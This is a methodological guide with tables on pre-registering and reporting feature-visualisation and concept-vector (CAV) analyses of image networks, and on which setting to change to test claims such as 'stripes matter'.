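| | Feature visualisation | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fix beforehand | Units, or a rule for choosing them | The exact claim, including what the concept is compared with |
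| | Objective, parameterisation, penalties, transformations and number of steps | Concept images, comparison images, layers and estimator |
| | Starting images | Number of comparison examples and runs |
| | A prediction, and new photographs to test it | The significance test and its threshold |
| Report afterwards | Pictures from every start, including unclear ones | Every analysis, including those that found nothing |
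| | Settings tried and rejected, with reasons | Accuracy on new images and variation between runs |
| | Activations for the pictures and for photographs | Results by layer, similarity to related concepts and dependence on position |
| | Whether the prediction succeeded | Size and direction of the effect |

The analyst can explore freely before fixing these choices, as long as the final test uses new images. Earlier studies can suggest how many comparison examples to use, but Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalibrating that number for each new network, layer or implementation.

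An analyst with time for only one more check should change the setting most likely to overturn the result if the claim is wrong. A third estimator is rarely the best choice when two already agree. The table lists a suggested change for each of several common claims, with everything else kept the same.

| Claim | What to change | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The shape in the picture comes from this unit | Target an unrelated unit | The shape is still there |
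| The unit responds to only one kind of thing | Start from averages of different groups of photographs | The pictures show different things, and photographs of each excite the unit |
| The unit doesn't respond to fine texture | Remove the smoothing penalty | Texture appears, and photographs of it excite the unit |
| The picture of a CAV shows its concept | Shuffle the labels of the examples | The picture still shows the concept |
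| Stripes matter, and not just any pattern | Compare stripes with dots instead of random images | The effect disappears or reverses |
| The effect comes from stripes, not from one set of photographs | Use a second collection of striped photographs | The effect disappears or reverses |
| The effect is the same throughout the network | Use another layer | The effect disappears or reverses |
| Networks trained for this task use the concept in the same way | Retrain with another random seed | The effect disappears or reverses |

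If the result changes, the analyst should report both versions and narrow the claim, for example from "stripes matter" to "stripes matter when compared with plain surfaces".
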